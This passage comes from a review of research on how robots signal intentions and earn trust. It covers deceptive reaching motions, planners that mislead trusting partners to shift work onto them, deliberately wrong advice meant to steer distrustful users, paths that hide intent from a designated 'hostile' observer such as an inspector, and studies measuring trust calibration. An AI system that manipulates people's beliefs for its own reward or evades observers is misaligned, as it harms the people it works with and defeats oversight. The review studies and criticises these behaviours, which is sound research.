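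Dragan and colleagues then had 12 people play a game against a real robot arm, in which they had to guess which of two bottles it was reaching for and take that bottle first. After two honest practice rounds, the arm made a deceptive reach. People then rated it as a better opponent but trusted it less. Seven of them thought the deception was intentional. Three of the other five attributed the odd movement to how the arm was built, saying, for example, that it had to stretch out first.

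Deception of this kind becomes less effective with repetition. When 51 people watched six movements each, the decoy strategy fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer by the sixth. If a robot always suggests the wrong one of two goals, people can learn to choose the other. In the most effective strategy overall, the robot began with a decoy and then chose at random between misleading and legible movements. Its deception worked better because the honest movements kept people believing it.

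People can enjoy being fooled by a robot and still trust it less. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that imitates street vendors who repeatedly pull a cone away before handing it over. Each of the 91 participants received a cone both with and without the tricks. The tricks made the handover more enjoyable and engaging, but people trusted the robot less and felt less safe. Nobody had told them to expect a performance, so the loss of trust might be smaller among people who had chosen to take part in one.

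### Clear to one person and obscure to another

A robot may have reason to inform some observers and not others. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* gives each observer a field of view and a weight w between −1 and 1, which is positive for friendly observers and negative for hostile ones. It looks for the path that maximises

Σ (w × L) over friendly observers + Σ (|w| × (1 − L)) over hostile observers

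where L is the legibility of the part of the path that the observer can see.

Suppose one friendly and one hostile observer have equal weights and both see everything. The total is then w × L + w × (1 − L) = w, so every path scores the same. The robot can favour one observer only if the two see different parts of its movement.

In one test, the friendly and hostile observers' fields of view partly overlapped, and a straight path scored 0.438 for both. The planner found a path that scored 0.540 for the friendly observer and stayed out of the hostile one's sight. Another path crossed both fields of view and scored 0.539 for the friendly observer and 0.294 for the hostile one. In a different scene, the hostile observer's field of view lay entirely inside that of a friendly observer with a lower weight. Misleading the hostile observer also lowered the friendly one's score, from 0.442 to 0.369.

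These scores come from the observer model, and no people watched the paths. The designer also decides who counts as hostile, and the formula would work the same way whether that person was a thief or a safety inspector. An inspector who saw only the misleading part of a movement would not know that the robot was clearer to somebody else.

### Misleading people without being designed to

Dragan expected that a robot with a correct model of people would communicate whenever this helped with its task. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows that such a robot would also communicate falsehoods whenever they helped. The robot knows both its own reward function and the person's, but the person has to infer the robot's reward function from its actions. Losey and Sadigh call a person trusting if they assume that the robot is just doing its job and not choosing its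 actions to influence them.

In one of their examples, a robot and a person set a table. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end, and either can bring up to two plates in each of two rounds. The robot loses 0.2 × u² points for carrying u plates in a round, and the person loses 0.25 × u². If the person knows these amounts, the robot brings two plates in each round and the person brings none. The robot earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 points, and the person earns 4.

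Now suppose the person doesn't know the robot's cost. The robot brings one plate in the first round and none in the second. A robot simply doing its job would bring a single plate only if its cost factor were at least 1/3, because otherwise the second plate would be worth the effort. The trusting person therefore concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates in the second round. With three plates on the table, the robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. The robot earns 0.4 points more than before, and the person earns two fewer.

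The trick may fail if the person realises that the robot takes their beliefs into account. If they already expect the robot's cost to be low, one missing plate doesn't convince them otherwise, and the robot does best by carrying all four. But if they have no idea what the cost is, they still end up carrying two plates.

In a second example, a simulated person and a robot push a table towards a goal. Each tries to minimize the table's final squared distance from the goal plus a penalty for their own effort. The robot's effort penalty is about five times the person's, but the person initially believes it is tiny and so expects the robot to do most of the pushing.

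The robot that treats the person as trusting begins by pulling the table away from the goal. The person concludes that the robot does not want to do the work and takes over. The pull takes extra effort, and the robot exerts more in total than robots that push towards the goal from the start. The overall value of its cost function is still lower, because the table ends up closer to the goal.

The person's overall cost is also lower, probably because the person started with a false belief and was waiting for help that would never have come. Pulling the table away corrected that belief, but it also falsely suggested that the robot did not care where the table ended up. If the simulated person didn't learn from the pull, the manoeuvre could leave the robot worse off than simply pushing.

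Losey and Sadigh also asked ten people to balance a pole on a simulated cart with a robot's help. In one condition, the robot tipped the pole over at the start to make people do more of the balancing. Unlike the robot in the table simulation, it followed a handwritten rule, so this study tests how people respond to such behaviour but not whether a planner would discover it. People steered for more of the time, and the pole was upright for less of it. They agreed much less that the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright (3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for a robot that always helped), though that was part of its goal. Yet they rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, at 5.05 and 5.45, so asking them only whether they understood the robot would not have revealed the deception.

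### Lowering trust on purpose

In the plate example, the robot gains at the person's expense. Manipulation can also increase the robot's reward when that reward is the success of the whole team. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites, as in the later study of trust rewards. It compared two assumptions about people who distrust the robot. One is that they ignore its advice and use their own judgement, and the other is that they do the opposite of what it recommends.

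If distrustful people do the opposite of what a robot advises, it can steer someone who never trusts it as easily as someone who always does. The worst case for the robot is a trust level of one half, where its advice has no influence. In the simulation, a failure lowered trust twice as much as a success raised it, so the robot could make a person predictable faster by losing trust than by gaining it. At middling levels of trust, it therefore gave wrong advice on purpose.

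If distrustful people merely ignore the advice, the robot has no reason to do this, because low trust only reduces its influence. Guo and colleagues did not test which assumption fits people working with robots, but they cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other.

A robot can perform worse and lose people's trust if it misjudges how they respond to advice they distrust. Guo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and an initial trust level of one third. The simulated people ignored advice they distrusted. A robot that expected this lost 711 points on average, and trust ended at 0.48. A robot that expected them to do the opposite of what it advised lost 809 points, and trust ended at 0.22. Adding a reward for gaining trust, which was largest at the early sites, closed about half of the gap in both points and trust. The robot still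 gave manipulative advice at the last site, where later trust no longer mattered.

### When people take advantage of a predictable robot

Some researchers deliberately make robots harder to understand, because people can exploit a robot they understand. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated self-driving car that earned reward for slowing down the driver near it. The car planned its moves by assuming the driver would always give the best response to whatever it did. Forty-five people online and ten at a steering wheel each met the car 36 times. They often gave way at first but did so less by the end, because they had learned what the car would do and how to get past it.

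The researchers then added λ × H(b) to the robot's reward, where H(b) is the entropy of the person's modelled belief about whether the robot will avoid a collision. This rewards the robot for keeping the person uncertain, the reverse of rewarding entropy reduction. A drone with the new reward switched at random between giving way early and giving way only at the last moment. Eleven people crossed its path 25 times, and it spent less time backing away from them than a predictable drone did. This doesn't necessarily mean that people gave way more, because a drone that sometimes holds its ground longer will back away less whatever people do.

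Unpredictability has a price, which Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tried to reduce. Their controller, published in July 2026, drives a car that must repeatedly merge into a lane in front of the same person. It estimates φ, the person's belief that the car will give way, and computes two costs from it:

influence cost = 0.8 × (1 − H(φ))² + 0.2 × φ²

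trust cost = 0.9 × H(φ)² + 0.1 × (1 − φ)²

Here H(φ) is the entropy of the belief. The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure, and the trust cost is low when the driver is sure. The smaller terms favour a driver who expects the car to push in (influence cost) or to give way (trust cost).

| Driver's belief that the car will give way | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
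| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Despite its name, the trust cost measures how certain the driver is, not trust. Like entropy reduction, it doesn't account for whether the driver is right. A driver who is wrongly convinced that the car will give way produces a trust cost of zero.

The controller simulates 100 possible sequences of movements and discards any whose estimated risk of a collision or a failed merge is too high. It then favours sequences with a low influence cost, a low trust cost or a low weighted mix of the two. Mun and colleagues tested a transparent version that used only the trust cost and an influence-seeking version that used only the influence cost. An adaptive version switched between the two between merges. It sought influence if fewer than 60% of the last five merges had succeeded, or if the driver's estimated belief that it would give way exceeded 70%.

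Thirty people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. They met each version in 20 merges, then rated it on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the median ratings.

| Version | Trust that it would behave safely | Comfort | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence-seeking | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Drivers learned that the transparent car would let them go first, and they took advantage of it. They got furthest along the road when driving near it, and further as the merges went on. The adaptive car held drivers back about as well as the influence-seeking one, and people trusted it significantly more. But their median trust rating for it was 3, still below the middle of the scale, and they felt as tense around it as around the influence-seeking car.

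The transparent car's cost function rewarded it both for being predictable and for making drivers expect it to give way. The ratings therefore can't show whether people trusted the car because they understood it or because it let them through.

### When influence is legitimate

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) defend influence in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. They argue that wherever a robot and a person affect each other, the robot's behaviour will change the person's. Even a car that always gives way influences drivers, by teaching them to push ahead. Designers therefore cannot avoid influence, but they can control it. Some tasks also require it, since a car cannot merge if nobody lets it in. Influence can sometimes benefit the person too, and Losey and Sadigh give the example of rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much deprives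 the patient of exercise.

The first objection to this influence is that it may not serve the person's interests. Sagheb and colleagues define it as behaviour that changes a person's strategy and increases the robot's reward, which leaves those interests out. In their driving study, the car again tried to hold people back. Twenty people met each of three controllers 60 times. The controller that influenced them most was the hardest to predict, and they felt they had to change their driving more to deal with it. It did not generally cause more collisions, and at intersections it caused fewer. However, Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars that keep cutting in front of people could make them drive more aggressively.

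People also have little chance to object to influence they don't notice. The participants who balanced the pole thought they understood the robot. Nearly half the players in the bottle game did not realise that the robot had deceived them on purpose. A person who learns that one robot's movements are feints may stop relying on honest signals from other robots.

We can't judge whether a robot's influence is legitimate by whether the person gains from it, because that doesn't separate informing from manipulating. In the table simulation, the person gained from a partly misleading action. In the plate example, a robot that really found carrying difficult could honestly show this by bringing one plate, and the person would still end up with two points instead of four.

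A better test is whether the person's belief becomes more accurate, which the log score measures. If a driver is 90% sure that a car will give way, lowering that belief to 50% makes it more accurate if the car is going to push in but less accurate if it is going to give way. BAIT's influence cost favours the change in both cases. The result also depends on which belief the designer scores. When the robot pulled the table away from the goal, the person learned something true about the robot's effort but something false about its goal, so a designer would have to score every belief that matters to the person's decision.

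A second test is whether the behaviour would still work on someone who knew how the robot chose it. A car that edges into a gap because it is about to merge passes, since drivers who know its method still have good reason to make room. The plate trick often fails. A designer would need the log-score test as well, because the drone that gives way at random passes this one. Knowing that it behaves randomly doesn't help anyone predict the next crossing. But the randomness makes people less sure of what the drone will do, so it would fail the log-score test whenever they would otherwise have predicted its behaviour correctly.

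Consent can justify some behaviour that would otherwise be unacceptable. People who play football against a robot accept that it will feint, and a patient can agree in advance to a robot that sometimes withholds help without saying when. Drivers on a public road, however, have not agreed to such behaviour.

For robots that deal with the public, engineers could build the first test into the planner. BAIT already discards movements that are too risky, and a similar rule could discard movements that would make a person's belief about the robot's next action less accurate. The rule would rely on a model of what the person believes, so designers would still have to check it with comprehension tests.

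A car that followed such a rule could still insist on merging, as long as it made this clear. Mun and colleagues tested a car of this kind with simulated drivers, who got just as far along the road as they did near the transparent car that gives way. They conclude that the car loses its influence because it is predictable. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive after being fairly sure of the car's behaviour for a while, even if the drivers were sure that it would not give way. A real driver who is certain that a car is about to pull in front may well brake. The study with 30 people did not include this version, so it is still unknown whether a car has to be hard to predict to be let in.

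## Whether people trust a robot more when they understand it

Designers often expect people to trust a robot that makes its intentions clear. The studies of merging cars could not show whether this is true, because the transparent car that drivers trusted most also let them go first. To test whether understanding itself raises trust, researchers have to vary how clearly a robot communicates while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same. They also have to measure trust separately from understanding, and the result can depend on how they measure trust.

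### How researchers measure trust

The quickest way to measure trust is to ask a single question. In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) had people meet three versions of a mobile robot and then rate their overall trust in each from 1 to 7. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018) asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the robot was trustworthy. But people can interpret such a question differently. One person may be rating the chance that the robot will hit them, and another whether it tells the truth.

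A scale combines several questions. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, used three statements about trust, such as "I trusted the robot to do the right thing at the right time". To check that people answer such items consistently, researchers calculate Cronbach's alpha. For k items that vary equally and have an average correlation of r, it is

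α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The three trust items had an alpha of 0.91, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.77 between items. Averaging several answers cancels out some of the random error in each. But a high alpha doesn't show that the items measure trust, since answers to three questions about how much people liked the robot could correlate just as strongly. Researchers also validate scales against other evidence, for example by checking that scores fall when a robot becomes less reliable.

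Even two established trust scales can measure different things. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, adapted two. On one, people judge the robot's performance, such as the percentage of the time it was reliable. The other is more about feelings, such as whether the robot's movements made people uneasy. A clumsy but friendly robot might score badly on the first and well on the second.

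One way to measure trust is to see how much people rely on a robot when they could lose something by watching it too closely or too little. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) gave people their own task to do while supervising a robot, and measured how willing they were to neglect the robot. In the first trials, people who had received an explanation of what the robot would do concentrated more on their own task than people who had not. After several trials, the two groups trusted the robot equally. These changes appeared in people's behavior but not in their survey answers.

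Whether an explanation appears to affect trust can also depend on when trust is measured. In Hunt's (2025) *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a computer firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Their trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained why, but it recovered better over time if the robot had explained.

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) uses correct predictions of a robot's actions as a second measure of trust, arguing that people trust a machine more if they can predict what it will do. This measure makes more sense as a test of comprehension, since people can also correctly predict that a robot will fail.

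### Clear movement helps coordination more than it raises trust

Most early tests of legible motion used videos. In Dragan and colleagues' 2015 experiment, 18 people from the local community instead prepared tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the ingredients from bins of the same colour.

Each person worked with three versions of the robot, knowing only that they were testing three "programs". The first moved functionally, reaching the cup without collisions but sometimes twisting and turning. The second took the predictable, efficient path, and the third exaggerated its reach to be legible. All the movements took the same time. The main comparison used an order in which the cups stood close together, so an efficient reach left it unclear which cup it was for.

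Participants recognised the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. However, they did not complete the order significantly sooner. Video recordings showed some of them hesitating partway through and looking back at the robot to check their guess. These participants had inferred the goal early but apparently weren't yet ready to rely on their guess.

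People trusted the functional robot significantly less than either of the others. They tended to rate the legible robot higher than the predictable one, but the difference in trust was not significant. With 18 people, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. It is less likely to detect a smaller one, so a smaller gain in trust is still possible.

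The low ratings for functional motion are also partly due to how Dragan and colleagues chose it. Their planner produces a different path each time, and they picked the least legible from a small set. The arm could seem to be reaching for the wrong cup until the very end, and one participant said that the robot "tricked me". The experiment is good evidence that people trust a robot less when it moves in an erratic, misleading way, but much weaker evidence that they trust it more when it exaggerates its motion than when it reaches efficiently.

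The participants' descriptions of the movements were also unreliable. They tended to rate legible motion as more predictable than an efficient reach, when it should have seemed less predictable, and their ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at 0.91. Some called the legible motion "direct" or "efficient" and wrongly remembered the efficient reach as starting towards the other cup. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalisation. People seem to have assumed that they would have expected the movement that was easiest to work with.

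To test this explanation, the researchers asked 16 people online to imagine how the robot would reach for a cup and then choose which of two videos matched their expectation. They did not have to infer the goal, and chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. The reported p-value of 0.025 is consistent with a one-sided test in which each person made two choices and 22 of the 32 favored the predictable motion. A two-sided test would give 0.05, so the support for the explanation is fairly weak.

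Rationalisation is a problem for any study that compares ratings of understanding with ratings of trust. If people rate a robot higher on everything when the task goes well, the two ratings will rise together even if neither affects the other.

People can also coordinate better with a robot without rating it more highly. Goyal and colleagues asked the pedestrians in their corridor about competence and discomfort, but not about trust. In an analysis added after the experiments, they measured how early the person and the robot resolved each encounter. At every moment, they calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction, and they counted the encounter as resolved once this predicted gap stayed at 80 centimetres or more. If the two are heading towards each other on lines 50 centimetres apart, for example, one of them still has to move aside.

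Without a communication reward, the robot and the person resolved the encounter 0.28 seconds before they were closest. The margin was 0.08 seconds when the robot signalled its destination, and between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds when it signalled a passing side. The version that picked a side at random had a margin of 1.22 seconds without adapting to the person, so the early agreement probably came from its signal, even though this signal had not raised its ratings for competence.

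The difference between behaviour and ratings was clearer among distracted pedestrians, who listened to a spoken passage and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. They resolved encounters 0.81 seconds ahead when the robot had no communication reward, and 1.78 or 2.35 seconds ahead with the two versions that signalled a side and adapted to the person. None of their ratings differed significantly between the three robots. Distracted people also gave more uniform ratings in general, which made differences harder to detect with a questionnaire.

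### Telling people what the robot will do, and why

Trust increased most in these studies when a robot signaled something people needed to know immediately. In Che, Okamura and Sadigh's experiment, 12 people repeatedly crossed a room while a wheeled robot crossed their path at a right angle. The robot gave priority to the person in half the trials and to itself in the other half.

One version of the robot only avoided collisions. A second predicted how people would respond to its movements and planned accordingly. A third used the same planner but could also signal the person through a wearable vibrating device. Three short pulses meant the robot would give way, and one long vibration meant it would go first.

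This planner is close to the outcome-only design, because it has no separate reward for legibility and is penalized for each message. It slowed down early when giving way because it predicted the person would then go ahead. In simulation, it sent a vibration only when it was unclear who should go first.

| | Collision avoidance only | Planned movement | Planned movement and vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
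| Person crossed in front when the robot gave them priority | 33% | 72% | 94% |
| Person crossed in front when the robot gave itself priority | 55% | 50% | 11% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 3.33 | 4.58 | 6.58 |

All three trust ratings differed significantly from one another. The best comparison is between the second and third versions, which differed only in whether the robot could send the vibration. The vibration reduced mistaken crossings in front of the robot from 50% to 11% and raised trust by two points.

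Che and colleagues describe their trust measure as exploratory. People rated all three versions together at the end, which may have encouraged them to spread out their answers. Each session also began with ten practice trials, after which the researchers revealed what the robot had intended, so participants could learn both what the vibrations meant and that they matched the robot's intentions. Their trust may have come as much from seeing this match as from the clarity of the signal.

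An instruction can change what people do without making them trust the robot more. In the study by Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 151 people worked online with a robot to carry a table out of a room, clicking to choose which way to turn it and watching the result on video. Turning it one way left the robot facing the door, so its camera could see the exit. The researchers made the other direction look quicker and excluded anyone who preferred the door-facing direction from the start. If the person and the robot chose different directions, the table did not move.

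The robot estimated how likely each person was to switch to its way after a disagreement. Finishing the task the robot's way was worth 20 points, and finishing it the person's way was worth 15. Each step of delay reduced the value by 10%, so the robot could gain by keeping to its way for two extra steps if the person then switched (20 × 0.9² = 16.2), but not for three (20 × 0.9³ = 14.6). If the person seemed unlikely to switch, the robot switched to the person's way.

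With a silent robot, 60% of people adopted its way of turning the table. When the robot could also tell them what to do, as in "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone did. When it could instead say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, which was not significantly more than with the silent robot.

The researchers compared trust using equivalence tests, which check whether two average ratings are close enough to count as the same, in this case within half a point on a five-point scale. The robot that gave instructions was completely successful at changing people's behaviour, but its trust ratings were equivalent to the silent robot's by this test.

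The robot that claimed to know best failed the equivalence test, which Nikolaidis and colleagues interpret as a loss of trust. But this result can also mean that the ratings varied too much to show whether trust fell. The participants' comments are more persuasive evidence of a loss, since some resented a robot that "thinks that he knows better than me". Participants who gave way after the first disagreement never heard the robot speak, so the averages probably understate the effect of its words in both talking versions.

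In two follow-up studies, the researchers changed the robot's sentence. Removing "I think" did not significantly change behaviour or noticeably change trust. When the robot instead gave a concrete reason, "I need to be able to see the door with my forward-facing camera", 94% of people switched, significantly more than the original 79%. Trust also appeared to rise, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). The researchers compared the follow-ups with ratings from the first study, so differences between the groups of participants could have affected the results.

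A reason may work better when people can check it. Nikolaidis and colleagues mention an earlier study by Koo and colleagues in which people drove better when told why the car was braking, such as for an obstacle ahead, than when told only that it was braking. Drivers could see the obstacle. People carrying the table could not see whether the robot knew the best way, but they could at least see which way its camera would point.

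### More information does not reliably add trust

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation by showing 150 people videos of a robot trying to open a medicine bottle. Everyone saw one successful attempt and one failure. One group saw only the videos. Three others also saw a live display of the steps the robot was planning, the forces on its gripper, or both. At the end of each video, a fifth group read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

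Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanation and repeatedly predicted which of eight actions the robot would take next. The table compares each group with the one that received no explanation.

| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Planned steps | Higher (p = 0.027) | Higher (p = 0.004) |
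| Forces on the gripper | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both displays | Higher (p = 0.019) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Text summary | No significant difference | Higher (p = 0.036) |

The text summary helped people predict the robot's behavior but did not significantly raise their trust. People who saw the planned steps trusted the robot significantly more than those who read the summary, but did not predict its behavior significantly better. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that a live display makes the robot seem to make rational decisions as it acts.

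These differences are uncertain because five groups make ten pairs, and a strict correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005. Two of the gains in prediction meet this standard, but none of the gains in trust do.

Every group saw the same success and the same failure, so the extra trust did not come from better evidence of how often the robot succeeded. In Lee and See's terms, the displays informed people about the robot's process rather than its performance. The display that people found reassuring was also not always the most relevant one. The part of the software that used force readings opened the bottle with the most complicated lock more often than the part that planned the steps. If Edmonds and colleagues had chosen explanations only by their effect on trust, they would have left out the display of forces.

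In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of information more systematically. They recruited 25 people on a university campus to steer a robot arm with a game controller. As in Liu and colleagues' study of legible assistance, the robot shared control with the user, but it displayed the inferred object on a tablet or announced it through headphones instead of exaggerating its movement.

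Every participant tried six interfaces in each of two tasks. In the shelving task, they put drinks on the top shelf and mustard on the bottom one. In the sorting task, which was more cluttered, they had to put three of the six objects on the table into the right recycling bins in a fixed order. After each task, they chose the interface they preferred.

| Interface | Feedback to the user | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
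|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | None, and no assistance | 4% | 8% |
| Silent assistance | None | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the inferred object | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes around all candidates, with names and confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse spoken | The name of the inferred object whenever it changes | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | The names and probabilities of the likeliest objects | 0% | 8% |

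All four kinds of feedback significantly increased agreement in both tasks compared with silent assistance. Belsare and colleagues measured agreement as the share of time the robot's inferred goal matched the user's assigned goal. Feedback also reduced how often the robot changed its inference. The inference software was identical in every version, so the improvement must have come from users steering differently once they knew what the robot had inferred. The four kinds of feedback did not differ significantly from one another, so a box around one object worked about as well as a full list of probabilities.

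Trust followed a different pattern. In the sorting task, sparse visual feedback raised the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, a significant increase after correction for multiple comparisons. The other three kinds of feedback did not raise trust significantly in that task, and none of the four did in the shelving task.

Sparse visual feedback raised average trust by 0.88 points in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, and by 0.96 points in the sorting task. Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect on trust depends on the task as well as the design, but the two increases are too similar to show that the task made a difference, even though only one was statistically significant.

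Preferences changed much more between tasks. Half the participants liked the detailed display best for shelving, and one said the confidence scores helped them understand the robot's thinking. The same person did not look at the scores in the sorting task. Another participant found the detailed spoken feedback too distracting. People can therefore prefer a display with more information without trusting the robot significantly more because of it.

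At the end of the study, people rated visual feedback significantly higher than spoken feedback for both understanding and trust. They always knew which interface they were using, so anyone who expected feedback to help could have rated it higher for that reason. Agreement is less open to this bias because the computer calculated it from the robot's inferences. However, Belsare and colleagues did not ask people to name the goal the robot had inferred, so they did not test comprehension directly.

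Other evidence suggests that different kinds of clarity affect different kinds of trust. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) describes an experiment in which explainability and legibility each significantly affected both trust in the robot's performance and moral trust. Predictability significantly affected only trust in performance, a difference that a single question about overall trust would have missed. The experiment found no significant interactions, so there was no sign that combining these qualities had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

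### Earning trust with encouragement

People can also come to trust a robot more for reasons that have little to do with understanding its intentions. Heron and Lau's participants worked with a small talking robot to solve a mystery about a missing laboratory robot. First they had to identify a suspect among 24 faces by asking the talking robot yes-or-no questions. Then they searched computer logs for the missing robot's location, with the talking robot's help if they wanted it.

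The neutral version of the robot answered questions and occasionally checked whether the person needed anything. The responsive version also offered help and adjusted what it said when people seemed frustrated or stuck. It gave encouragement in 36% of its exchanges and expressed empathy in 13%, while the neutral version did neither.

The responsive robot scored 67 out of 100 on the scale that emphasised people's experience, and the neutral robot scored 39. On the scale that emphasised performance, the responsive robot scored 77 and the neutral one 59. Overall task accuracy did not differ significantly, at 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one.

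These results come from only 24 of the 29 people Heron and Lau tested. They excluded five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. When they included everyone, the estimated effects on the two scales fell from 15 and 13 points to about 7 each, and the uncertainty ranges included zero. They acknowledge that the robot's behaviour might have affected its speech recognition, in which case excluding those sessions could have exaggerated the effect. The assignment to groups was also not fully random, because they gave replacement participants the next free slot.

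The responsive robot may also have deserved some of the extra trust. It gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral robot. Of its 14 users, 9 identified the right suspect, compared with 3 of the neutral robot's 10. This difference was not significant either, but the sample was too small to rule out a real benefit.

The experiment varied how supportive the robot was but not how clearly it revealed its plans. A robot trained on trust ratings might therefore raise them more easily by encouraging people than by making its behaviour understandable.

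### Separate effects and small studies

Coordination, understanding and trust can each improve without the others. The distracted pedestrians coordinated better without rating the robot more highly, and the text summary helped people predict the bottle-opening robot without significantly raising their trust. Heron and Lau's robot may have gained trust without making its plans any clearer. Rewarding a robot for one of these won't necessarily produce the others, so a designer who wants all three has to measure each of them.

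Trust may rise most when a signal gives people information that affects what they do next and they can soon see whether it was true. The vibrating device met both conditions. People could not check the robot's claim that it knew the best way to carry a table, and viewers could do little with the force display. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on comparisons across different robots, tasks and questions. No single study has varied how useful a signal is separately from whether people can check it.

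Small samples also limit the evidence. The experiments in which people worked or moved around with a real robot had 12 to 45 participants each, and those that measured trust had at most 29. Small studies miss modest effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find, because only unusually large differences reach statistical significance. The two online or video-based studies were larger, but watching a video involves no physical risk, and trust is supposed to be a willingness to depend on a robot when something could go wrong.

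Many participants were students or other young adults. Goyal and colleagues' first group had an average age of 22, and Che and colleagues' participants were aged 23 to 33. Belsare and colleagues have not yet tested their interfaces with people who have motor impairments, who would depend on the arm every day and might value a detailed display differently.

Most of the sessions also lasted less than an hour and a half, so they mainly measured first impressions. Rosenthal and Carter's explanation lost its effect within a few trials, once people had seen the robot at work. A worker who shares a bench with a robot arm for months will have much more evidence about it than any participant in these studies. Clear communication may then affect trust less, or it might affect trust more if the worker has had time to learn that the signals are reliable.

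Knowing that a study compares several versions of a robot can influence participants' ratings, even when they don't know what the researchers expect. Someone who tries three robots and then rates them together can easily guess that the ratings should differ. The studies by Nikolaidis and Edmonds reduced this problem by having each person see and rate only one version. They found less convincing gains in trust than the large increase Che and colleagues found when people rated three versions side by side.

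## Whether communication makes trust match the robot's reliability

Raising trust helps only if people trust a robot less than it deserves. If a robot often fails, people who trust it more will leave it to do tasks they should have done themselves. Designers therefore need to aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the robot's reliability. Making the robot's intentions clear doesn't guarantee this on its own.

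### A clearer robot and a worse team

Suppose the arm, with its success rates of 95% for bottles and 60% for cups, reaches for 100 of each. Each time, a person can let it carry on or step in and lift the object themselves. A safe lift by the arm earns the pair one point, because it saves the person some work. A dropped object loses them four points, and stepping in earns nothing. On average, leaving a bottle to the arm is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 points, and leaving a cup is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 point.

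Now an engineer makes the arm's movements clearer. People can tell at once which object it is reaching for, and they find the arm more impressive. They step in less often for bottles, which is an improvement, but they also step in less often for cups, because they can't tell from the movement how often cups slip.

| | Unclear arm | Clear arm | Clear arm with known success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
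| Trust rating, out of 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Bottles left to the arm | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Cups left to the arm | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| Team reward | +22.5 | −8.75 | +75 |

The clear arm has the highest trust rating and the lowest team reward, even though its users always know its target. In the last column, people use the same clear movement to decide when to step in, because it shows them early that the arm is going for a cup and they know what that means.

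### Reliance when the robot is right and when it is wrong

One way to measure calibration is to compare how often people rely on the robot in the cases where it would succeed and in those where it would fail:

P(person relies | robot right) − P(person relies | robot wrong)

People leave 55% of safe lifts and 34% of lifts that end in a drop to the unclear arm, a difference of 20 percentage points after rounding. They leave 89% and 82% to the clear arm, so the difference falls to about 8 points. The difference is 50 points for people who know the success rates and zero for someone who always or never relies on the robot.

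This measure doesn't account for how many points a drop loses. When a drop loses four points, a person should rely on the arm only if its chance of success is above 80%. If a drop lost only one point, leaving a cup to the arm would gain 0.2 points on average, so the best policy would be to let it lift everything. The difference would then be zero, even though nobody would be making a mistake.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a measure that does count the cost. Their trust calibration distance is

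T = best possible total reward − total reward obtained

In the example, the best possible total is 155 points, which a person would earn by leaving all 155 safe lifts to the arm and stepping in for the other 45. The distance is 132.5 for the unclear arm and 163.75 for the clear one. Even for people who know the success rates, it is 80, because they can't foresee which few bottles will slip or which cups would have been fine. The distance therefore reflects both misplaced trust and bad luck, so it is more useful for comparing two designs on the same task than as a standalone measure.

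Henrique and Santos applied the measure to records of people taking advice from AI programs, not robots. In one set, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in videos of the bowel, first alone and then after seeing a program's diagnosis. With one point for each correct answer and minus one for each wrong answer, their 8,619 diagnoses earned 5,229 points before the advice and 5,979 after it. The program alone earned 6,303, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting its advice.

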